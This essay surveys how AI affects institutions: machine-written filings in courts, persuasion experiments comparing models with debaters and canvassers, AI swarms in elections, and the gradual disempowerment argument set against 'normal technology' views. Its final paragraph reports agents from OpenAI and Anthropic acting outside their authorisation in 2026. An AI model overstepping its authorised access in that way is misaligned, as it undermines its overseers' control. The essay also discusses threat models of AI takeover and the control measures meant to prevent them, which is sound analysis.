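Printing also made it much cheaper to produce convincing text. Gutenberg's press was working by the 1450s, and printers soon used it for forged prophecies and witch-hunting manuals as well as Bibles. In time, institutions developed ways of deciding what to trust. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, and Britain passed its first copyright law in 1710. This precedent suggests that readers and officials learn to ignore a sign that has become easy to produce and find another. The freelancing employers did the same when they turned from cover letters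 to previous work.

Hartzog and Silbey give an example in a footnote. Commercial databases offered law schools discounts if they trained students on the companies' products, and the schools responded by building free public collections of legal materials online. This weakens Hartzog and Silbey's general pessimism, because an institution under pressure from a technology company used technology to strengthen itself.

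The history of print also supports the opposite case. More than 200 years passed between Gutenberg's press and the first scientific journal, and Europe fought its wars of religion in between, partly through printed pamphlets. Harari adds that a printing press could only spread what people had written, whereas AI can write. Societies used to face only as many pamphlets, grant applications and lawsuits as people were willing to write. Language models weaken that limit, and they have gone from GPT-4 to the systems of late 2026 in less than four years, while a court can take that long to adopt a single rule.

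Institutions can also adapt in ways that harm the people they serve. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, expects cheap legal writing to cause a boom in lawsuits, and notes that courts have coped with heavy caseloads by limiting people's rights. He would rather courts use AI to handle more cases. That would protect access to the courts, but it would also give more of the work to systems whose reasons, according to Hartzog and Silbey, nobody can examine.

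More people may be going to court without lawyers. A working paper by Shah and Levy examines the share of American federal filings that come from people without attorneys. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites it as a hint that AI may be helping these people get to court, and perhaps win, although Shah and Levy do not draw that conclusion. The number of filings does not show whether the claims are sound. If they are sound claims that people could not bring before, the extra filings are a gain for the rule of law, even if they inconvenience judges. If most are weak, the courts are in the same position as the journal with 240 bad submissions.

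Cheaper writing may not lower the cost of justice either. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that it won't by default, because clients find legal work hard to evaluate and its value often depends on what the other side does. If one party uses a model to file twice as many motions, the other must answer them, and a judge must read both the motions and the responses. The newsletter therefore favors reforming how courts decide cases and who may offer legal services.

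How much machine writing can damage an institution depends heavily on whether the institution may refuse submissions. *Clarkesworld* adapted in about a month because its editor could refuse all stories while he decided what to do. A grant agency can limit each applicant to six proposals. A court has far less freedom, because a person who receives an eviction notice has a right to answer it, and a judge may not discard the answer merely because a machine probably wrote it.

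## Can machines persuade people better than people can?

Elections, juries and charities depend on what people believe, so a machine that changes minds affects institutions more directly than one that only wastes a judge's time with briefs. Persuasion is also a good test of ability, because models learned to argue from human writing and researchers can measure whether a model or a person changes someone's opinion more. Whether Harari is right to fear bots that befriend voters depends partly on the result.

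### From written messages to conversations

In 2023, AI models persuaded people about as well as ordinary writers did. Cunningham looked at six papers from that year that compared persuasive writing by models and by humans. The models did fairly well in all six, but no paper showed clear signs that they were better. Robb Willer's group at Stanford ran one of the experiments, which Stanford's *AI’s Powers of Political Persuasion* describes. Thousands of people stated their positions on controversial topics before and after reading a message written by GPT-3 or by a person. They could not reply to the messages.

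*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a study of 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant had a typed conversation with a model instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and could argue back. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

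A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it by about 9. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. However, these points don't measure how many votes changed. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 may have changed sides, but someone who moves from 80 to 90 has only become more certain.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

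| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most promising reply | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3, possibly chance |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
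| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Imitating about 9,000 successful conversations barely helped. The second model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion, and it chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method resembles how training on human ratings uses tacit knowledge. People may not know what would change their minds, but their answers before and after a conversation reveal it.

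Telling the model to use facts worked best of the eight strategies in the study. Some well-known techniques, such as moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent accurate with the instruction to use facts and 78 percent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

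The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The models may have made false claims because they had to produce so many arguments that they ran out of sound ones.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and skilled people persuade, in three experiments on ten British policy questions and a fourth on charitable giving, with 6,923 participants in all. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

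The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 conversations or more in their careers.

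The models moved opinion by about 13 points. The human results in the table are relative to a chat about a neutral subject. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
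| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement over the first experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

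No individual beat the AI average either. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points. The models therefore surpassed people in the strong sense of beating the best single person, but only among those who took part. Experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators might do better.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is much more certain. But participants gave away money they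 had just received from the researchers, which is easier than committing £20 a month from their own wages.

### More claims in less time

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Over six replies, that comes to about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debater. The AI averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length. It then made about 12 claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI argued about as well per word as a coached debater, and that it had won by writing over five times as much.

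The number of claims closely predicted persuasion for both people and models. The number of claims may not have caused the persuasion, because the limits changed the length and speed of the replies together. If claims matter, participants may have added up the arguments, found one among many that suited them, or taken a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

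Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Their suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong. They had little time to check the claims. With 37 claims in about 14 minutes of conversation, they had roughly 23 seconds for each, including the time to type replies.

The experiments' rules may have exaggerated the machines' lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep machine-written text out of the human replies, but this kept debaters from using paragraphs prepared in advance, which a campaign office would use. The experiments also used only text, and canvassers may do better when people can see and hear them.

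Personal tailoring added little in the 2025 study. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's reasons for holding a view, and in some cases details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The result counts against the fear that AI will find each voter's weak spot from a few personal details. It is weaker evidence about Harari's worry, because the participants had no existing relationship with these models. An assistant that has helped someone every day for a year would have far more information about them, and they might trust it.

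### From an experiment to an electorate

The researchers paid their participants, and the political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. An unpaid voter at home can close the chat after one message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between reaching voters and persuading them.

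Suppose an election has a million voters, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000 people, have such a conversation. If it raises a candidate's support among them by 10 points, she gains 1,000 votes, or 0.1 points of the total vote. If all those votes come from her only opponent, the gap between them changes by 2,000 votes. That could decide a very close race, but it wouldn't change the result of most.

The effect may also be smaller than ten points in an election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a *Nature* study with more than 2,000 participants. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. Voters probably have firmer opinions of a famous candidate than of a particular policy.

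| Voters reached | Effect on each | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 3.9 points | 0.04 points |
| 1% by each side | 10 points in opposite directions | 0 |
| 20% | 1 point | 0.2 points |

The last row shows that a weak influence on many people can matter more than a strong influence on a few. That row also describes the most realistic way for chatbots to reach voters, because many people already ask them about politics. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) adds that about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. The 1-point effect in the table is only an assumption, though, because a chatbot answering a question normally isn't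 instructed to persuade anyone.

The effect shrinks further over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three political experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up to the fourth experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

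### Counterfeit people

A machine could also influence voters without winning an argument, by pretending to be one of them. In *The Atlantic* in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanded laws against making them (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that those who control people's attention can get them to give in without informing them (quoted in Wadler, 2023, *The Problem with Counterfeit People*).

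AI systems could cause the harm Dennett described without being unusually eloquent. A law requiring them to identify themselves might not make them less persuasive, because studies so far have not found that labelling a message as machine-written weakens its effect. It would still let people know when a message came from a machine, which matters for consent.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how someone could use many counterfeit people together. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time.

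The main danger is false consensus, because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a new law in an online forum, with 400 in favour and 600 against. One operator then adds 400 invented members who support it. Now 800 of 1,400 members, or 57 percent, appear to be in favour, although nobody has changed their mind. The invented members only have to sound like ordinary people for a reader to mistake one operator's messages for 400 independent opinions.

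Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are run. They also report a result that seems to count against their concern. During Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as a sign of the limits of human-run operations, which AI could overcome. It could equally mean that propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and making propaganda easier to write would not change that.

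In the preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect fears about AI's effect on public opinion to prove exaggerated, because most people will continue to consume little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce at scale. They see more risk in AI helping groups that previously could not afford to monitor people or produce propaganda, and in governments building their own narratives into models.

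Worry about AI and elections is widespread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's sceptical review *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people were concerned about AI-made fake content. In a survey of AI researchers, 79 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. But neither survey measured whether AI had changed anyone's vote.

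The two sides mostly agree that AI makes propaganda cheaper, but they disagree about whether cost had limited it. Only evidence from AI swarms operating in public could settle that. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which examines influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, concluded that the full capabilities of swarms were still emerging.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

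Shortly before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 percent of first-preference votes. With so wide a margin, the fake could hardly have changed the result, although it might have in a close race.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 involved far more AI material. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Javaid's KPBS report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 percent of the 2026 spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Javaid notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown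 in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

The strategists and analysts interviewed for the report did not think the advertisements had been decisive. Many were absurd, such as one that put a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies inside a Trojan horse. One Texas voter remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall any details.

The advertisements may have had an effect despite these losses. A candidate who lost with 47 percent of the vote might have received 46 without them, and campaigns often spend most where they fear losing. Measuring the effect would require comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. The midterms are also weak evidence about chatbots, because a viewer cannot argue with an advertisement, and in the 2025 experiments conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message.

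An Iranian operation came closer to Dennett's fear. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Whether the stories changed any reader's opinion is unknown. To get past the editors at those outlets, the writing only had to be as good as an ordinary reporter's.

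Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most of them could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material.

Campaigns have begun trying to influence these chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a service that tracks how models describe candidates and suggests ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*, according to Xinhua. In the survey of voters' plans, only 1 percent called AI their most credible source of election information, but many more intend to consult it. The companies that decide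 how a model answers political questions may therefore gain more influence than any campaign that uses one to persuade voters.

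## If machines surpass people, does authority pass to them?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund distinguishes expertise from authority by asking anyone who claims to rule because they know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same distinction applies to AI. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind still leaves the vote with the voter, and a program that analyses cases better than a judge has no power to rule on them.

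Some accounts of authority do give weight to being right. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act on their own reasons more successfully by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. By that test, a hiker in fog should obey a mountain guide, and might one day have to obey a machine. But Raz made an exception for matters that people ought to decide for themselves, even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry. His test is also hard to apply to governments, because citizens who disagree about the purpose of a pension system will also disagree about who is most often right about pensions.

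Bail decisions show that better predictions don't by themselves confer authority. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on New York City arrests to predict which defendants would miss their court dates. In simulations, its choices could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The law still gives the decision to a judge, whom the defendant's lawyer can address and a higher court can reverse. A prediction also doesn't determine how high the risk must be to justify jailing someone whom no court has convicted.

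### How an adviser becomes the decision-maker

A system can gain power over decisions without any change in the law. Suppose an official decides 2,000 benefit claims with the help of a system that recommends yes or no. The system is right 95 percent of the time and the official 85 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 1,615 claims | 285 claims |
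| System wrong | 85 claims | 15 claims |

The official and the system disagree about 370 claims, and the system is right about 285 of those, or 77 percent. The official makes 300 mistakes if she always follows her own opinion, but only 100 if she signs every recommendation. A conscientious official will therefore learn to sign. The law still names her as the person who decides, but her opinion no longer affects any claim.

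Her opinion would still be useful, because the 370 disagreements include 85 of the system's 100 mistakes. A colleague who closely examined only those claims could correct most of the mistakes. This works only if she judges each claim before she sees the recommendation, which takes as long as working without the system. An office that bought the system to save time is unlikely to keep doing that.

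In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, so the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable.

People do not always defer to machines, though. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law raised the release rate only slightly. Judges often overruled the recommendations, and over time they moved back towards their old habits. Unlike the benefits official, a judge has high status and lifelong confidence in her own judgment, and she rarely learns which of her decisions were wrong.

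### Decisions the law keeps for people

European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the rule did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and the banks made the loan decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court looked at who decides in practice, so having a bank clerk sign off is not enough to avoid the rule.

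An Australian court reached nearly the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official typed details into a template, and software produced a letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer from interest on his debt. Nobody at the tax office read the letter before it went out. When the office later demanded the interest, two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge objected that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how offices now make decisions.

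The majority reserved authority for human minds, and the Australian taxpayer lost protection because the machine's output did not count as a decision. People scored by SCHUFA gained protection when a court treated such output as a decision. A rule that only people can decide may therefore leave citizens worse off, unless the office is also bound by what its machines send out.

German authorities may fully automate an administrative act only if a statute allows it and the official would have had no discretion. Under this rule, a computer may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it may not decide whether hardship justifies waiving the fee. This limit roughly matches what software can check, since it can confirm a calculation but has no correct answer to compare with a judgment about hardship.

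Courts have started to use language models for narrower tasks. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. The answer depends on how people use the word, so a model trained on their writing can provide reasonable evidence. Newsom described the exercise in a separate opinion and did not use the model's answer to decide the case. The American Arbitration Association went further in late 2025 by introducing an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and that consent, rather than the system's accuracy, gives it authority. A human arbitrator reviews the draft award.

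An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, *Judge AI* (2025), suggests why accuracy would be hard to establish. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The judges had leaned towards the more sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent whichever defendant was more sympathetic. Whether the model did better or worse than the judges depends on whether a judge's role is to apply the rules or to soften them with a sense of justice, and more test cases would not settle that.

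### The argument for gradual disempowerment

None of these laws would matter much if institutions stopped paying attention to what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any machine seizing power or disobeying an order. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
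2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
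5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich without workers can spend the money on changing the law.
6. If all of them drift in this way, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Competition speeds up the transfer of authority to AI. A company that keeps human managers when its rivals use cheaper and faster AI loses customers, and a state that keeps human analysts may fall behind its enemies. Each can see the danger and still delegate, because a company or state that held back alone would only hurt itself.

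A state's budget illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose a government collects 1,000 billion euros a year, of which 700 billion comes from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the workforce goes on strike for a year, the government loses 70 billion. After automation it still collects 1,000 billion, but only 100 billion comes from taxes on wages, so the same strike costs it 10 billion. Citizens have the same votes as before, but the government loses less money if it ignores them and they strike.

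Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and can therefore neglect their citizens. They expect something similar in the law. If AI systems write contracts and statutes that only other AI systems can understand, people may remain sovereign in name but have no practical way to use the courts.

Culture has also depended on people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a short review of the paper, highlights its point that a culture could not stray far from what kept its members alive and productive without dying out along with them. A culture that machines produce and spread would not face that limit.

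### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the third step, especially the claim that formal rights lose their force once institutions no longer need the people who hold them. If votes, property and courts still protect people whom institutions don't need, automation could make everyone idle without making them powerless.

Retired people are some evidence against the premise. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But retired people have working children, and workers expect to retire, so this spending may still depend on people whose work the state needs.

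The evidence on oil is mixed too. Norway found its oil after it had built strong democratic institutions, and has kept them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists still argue that it does. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and clerks, so even Norway does not test the full premise.

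*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a harsher comparison, with the horses and mules that tractors and motor vehicles replaced in the United States. Most of that animal population disappeared. The obvious objection is that people, unlike horses, have votes, property and lawyers. The paper replies that institutions protect a weak party by making conflict cause losses for the strong one, which works only while those losses are large compared with what the strong party can produce. Laws could still bind after people had lost all other leverage, but people would then depend on whoever enforced the laws.

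Legal scholars tend to trust the law more. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could act and be held liable, and considers the objection that such companies would hasten disempowerment. It replies that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that those powers will be enough, whereas Kulveit and colleagues accept that people will keep the vote but doubt that it will be enough.

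### Would obedient machines prevent it?

Several commenters raised a different objection when discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an internet forum. They argued that if every AI system faithfully served its user, people would ask their assistants what was going wrong and what to do about it. One pointed out that companies already pay shareholders who know little about what the companies do, and that companies run by AI could do the same. This commenter expected power to concentrate among a few people, and could not think of a plausible way for shareholders, politicians and everybody else all to lose out.

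Another participant, defending the paper, said that much of the harm would come from competition rather than disobedience. A chief executive who notices that her company is doing damage may be unable to stop if all her rivals are doing the same. A further reply, about wisdom, was that an assistant that respects someone's wishes will not make him think about a problem he would rather ignore.

The objection weakens the last step, in which everyone loses power, more than the earlier ones. Some owners would probably keep control of very productive machines. For a citizen with no shares, whose work nobody needs, it may matter little whether the power went to machines or to their owners. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats the two cases alike. If AI remains a tool, the danger depends on how much the people who control it care about everyone else.

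*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Patients already rely on this kind of indirect control. They cannot supervise their surgeon, but a medical board can strike her off and a court can award damages. But the board works because its members understand surgery about as well as the surgeon does.

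In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises these scenarios for leaving out resistance. He observes that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback only where it makes matters worse. In their account, societies slide towards catastrophe without strikes, new parties or bans. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He calls the resulting upheaval a social singularity and thinks it might come before any major advance in AI.

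Jedlička is right that history contains more conflict than the six steps do. But resistance has usually worked by withholding labour, taxes or military service, all of which automation would make less valuable. If he is right about the timing, people will resist early, while they still have all three to withhold. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, treats the problem as potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is.

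### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the pace that such scenarios assume. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from making products with it, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest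 where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that people gained it through tools and organisations rather than through larger brains than their ancestors had. How much a capable system can do therefore depends on the access people give it. The two authors list ways to limit that access, such as audits, monitoring, minimal permissions and automatic shutdown. None of these requires the supervisor to be cleverer than the system, just as an accountant can catch a fraudulent trader without being able to trade. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that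 they did it.

They also answer the argument from competition. They say a system will have to perform well on less important decisions before a company hands it important ones, and companies that skip this step will suffer. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while its more careful rival Waymo kept expanding.

That reply works well for cars because everyone can see a crash. It is weaker for the benefits office, where the system's hundred wrong decisions are scattered among 2,000 claims and most victims do not know there was a mistake. Competition discourages recklessness only when customers or regulators can recognise it, and a government office has no competitors.

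Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude's success in getting participants to give away their bonus money is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though the rules favoured fast typing.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

The other account denies that language models are the kind of thing that could take over. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They say that when someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, the software connects that person with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. In their view, people mistake the result for a mind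 because they are used to learning from characters they know to be fictional.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, denies that models have beliefs, desires, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. Telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing that it will run wild makes as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

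Farrell and colleagues think the comparison should make people expect more from the technology, and they don't share LeCun's lack of concern. Print helped bring about the French Revolution, and markets and bureaucracies transformed societies, though none of them has a mind. Each did so by simplifying. The price of wheat compresses harvests, fuel costs and demand into one number, so a baker can plan without knowing anything about farming. A census does something similar for a government. A language model simplifies written culture, and like the others it loses information.

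The details a simplification leaves out affect who gains and who loses. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good wheat with poor wheat until the blend just reached the higher grade. Farmers knew somebody was cheating them but found it hard to explain how, because the rules looked purely technical.

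Models that do well on average have a similar weakness. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, of which 100 describe a situation nobody foresaw. Its staff would handle 97 percent of the ordinary letters and 80 percent of the unusual ones correctly. A model would handle 99 percent of the ordinary letters correctly but only 20 percent of the unusual ones. The model would get more letters right overall, 9,821 to the staff's 9,683, but it would fail 80 of the 100 people with unusual problems, while the staff would fail 20. Farrell and Shalizi add that a human official who meets a strange case may come to understand the policy better, while a program usually applies the pattern it already has, sometimes with great confidence.

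### Why a better optimiser would not replace an office

Some enthusiasts expect AI to replace bureaucracy altogether, with thousands of obedient agents carrying out a leader's orders. Farrell and Shalizi answer with the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of both artificial intelligence and the study of administration. The American agency that created public jobs in the 1930s had to help the unemployed at once and also revive the economy. These aims called for different projects, and there was no common unit for comparing the aims, so officials at every level had to keep working out compromises. A computer can find the most efficient way to meet a goal, but somebody must first make the political choice of how much of one goal to give up for another.

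Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would simply strengthen whoever is at the top. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to improve the statistics. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, junior officials can shape the documents the models use. Rulers who have a model trained to avoid embarrassing subjects could also fail to learn about problems as a result. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took the grain, and more than 30 million people starved. They cautiously predict that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

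By their account, belief in superhuman AI has already affected one government. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the American government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person answered that it did not matter, because AI as capable as people would arrive in 2026 and make most of the posts unnecessary. This is the kind of reaction Jedlička describes, in which the expectation that a machine will surpass experts becomes a reason to do without them before any machine has done so.

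Narayanan and Kapoor say less about such changes. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell points out that they do not rule out sweeping social consequences, but that as computer scientists they offer few specific arguments about what those would be.

### Both accounts and the agents of 2026

By late 2026 companies were running AI agents that planned long tasks, used software and worked in groups. The agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof worked for 88 hours. The comparison with a library catalogue now fits badly, because a catalogue does nothing until a reader opens a drawer. Shalizi's remark about thermostats fits badly too. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, and the trained system will try another approach when the first one fails, which is at least as much of a goal as a thermostat has. Shalizi noted that developers could train a model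 towards something other than the distribution of its texts, but he did not pursue what would follow if they trained it to succeed at tasks.

The comparison with bureaucracies has held up much better. Ten thousand copies of a model that divide up a problem and exchange messages resemble a large office more than a single mind. Shalizi tells how Simon and Allen Newell first ran their theorem-proving program in January 1956. Their computer had not arrived, so they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his children and some students, and each person carried out one part of the program. The group proved the theorems, although no one in it was responsible for the proof.

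An office can also pursue an aim that none of its members would choose. Denying that models have minds is therefore less reassuring than comparing them to a card catalogue makes it seem. Farrell and Shalizi would agree, since they call older institutions monstrous to the people those institutions harm.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorisation several times, and the companies responded by pausing some training and testing and tightening their controls. These incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is the question that matters. They also show that the developers with the most expertise lacked the limits on access that the essay relies on, although those developers could still stop the work.

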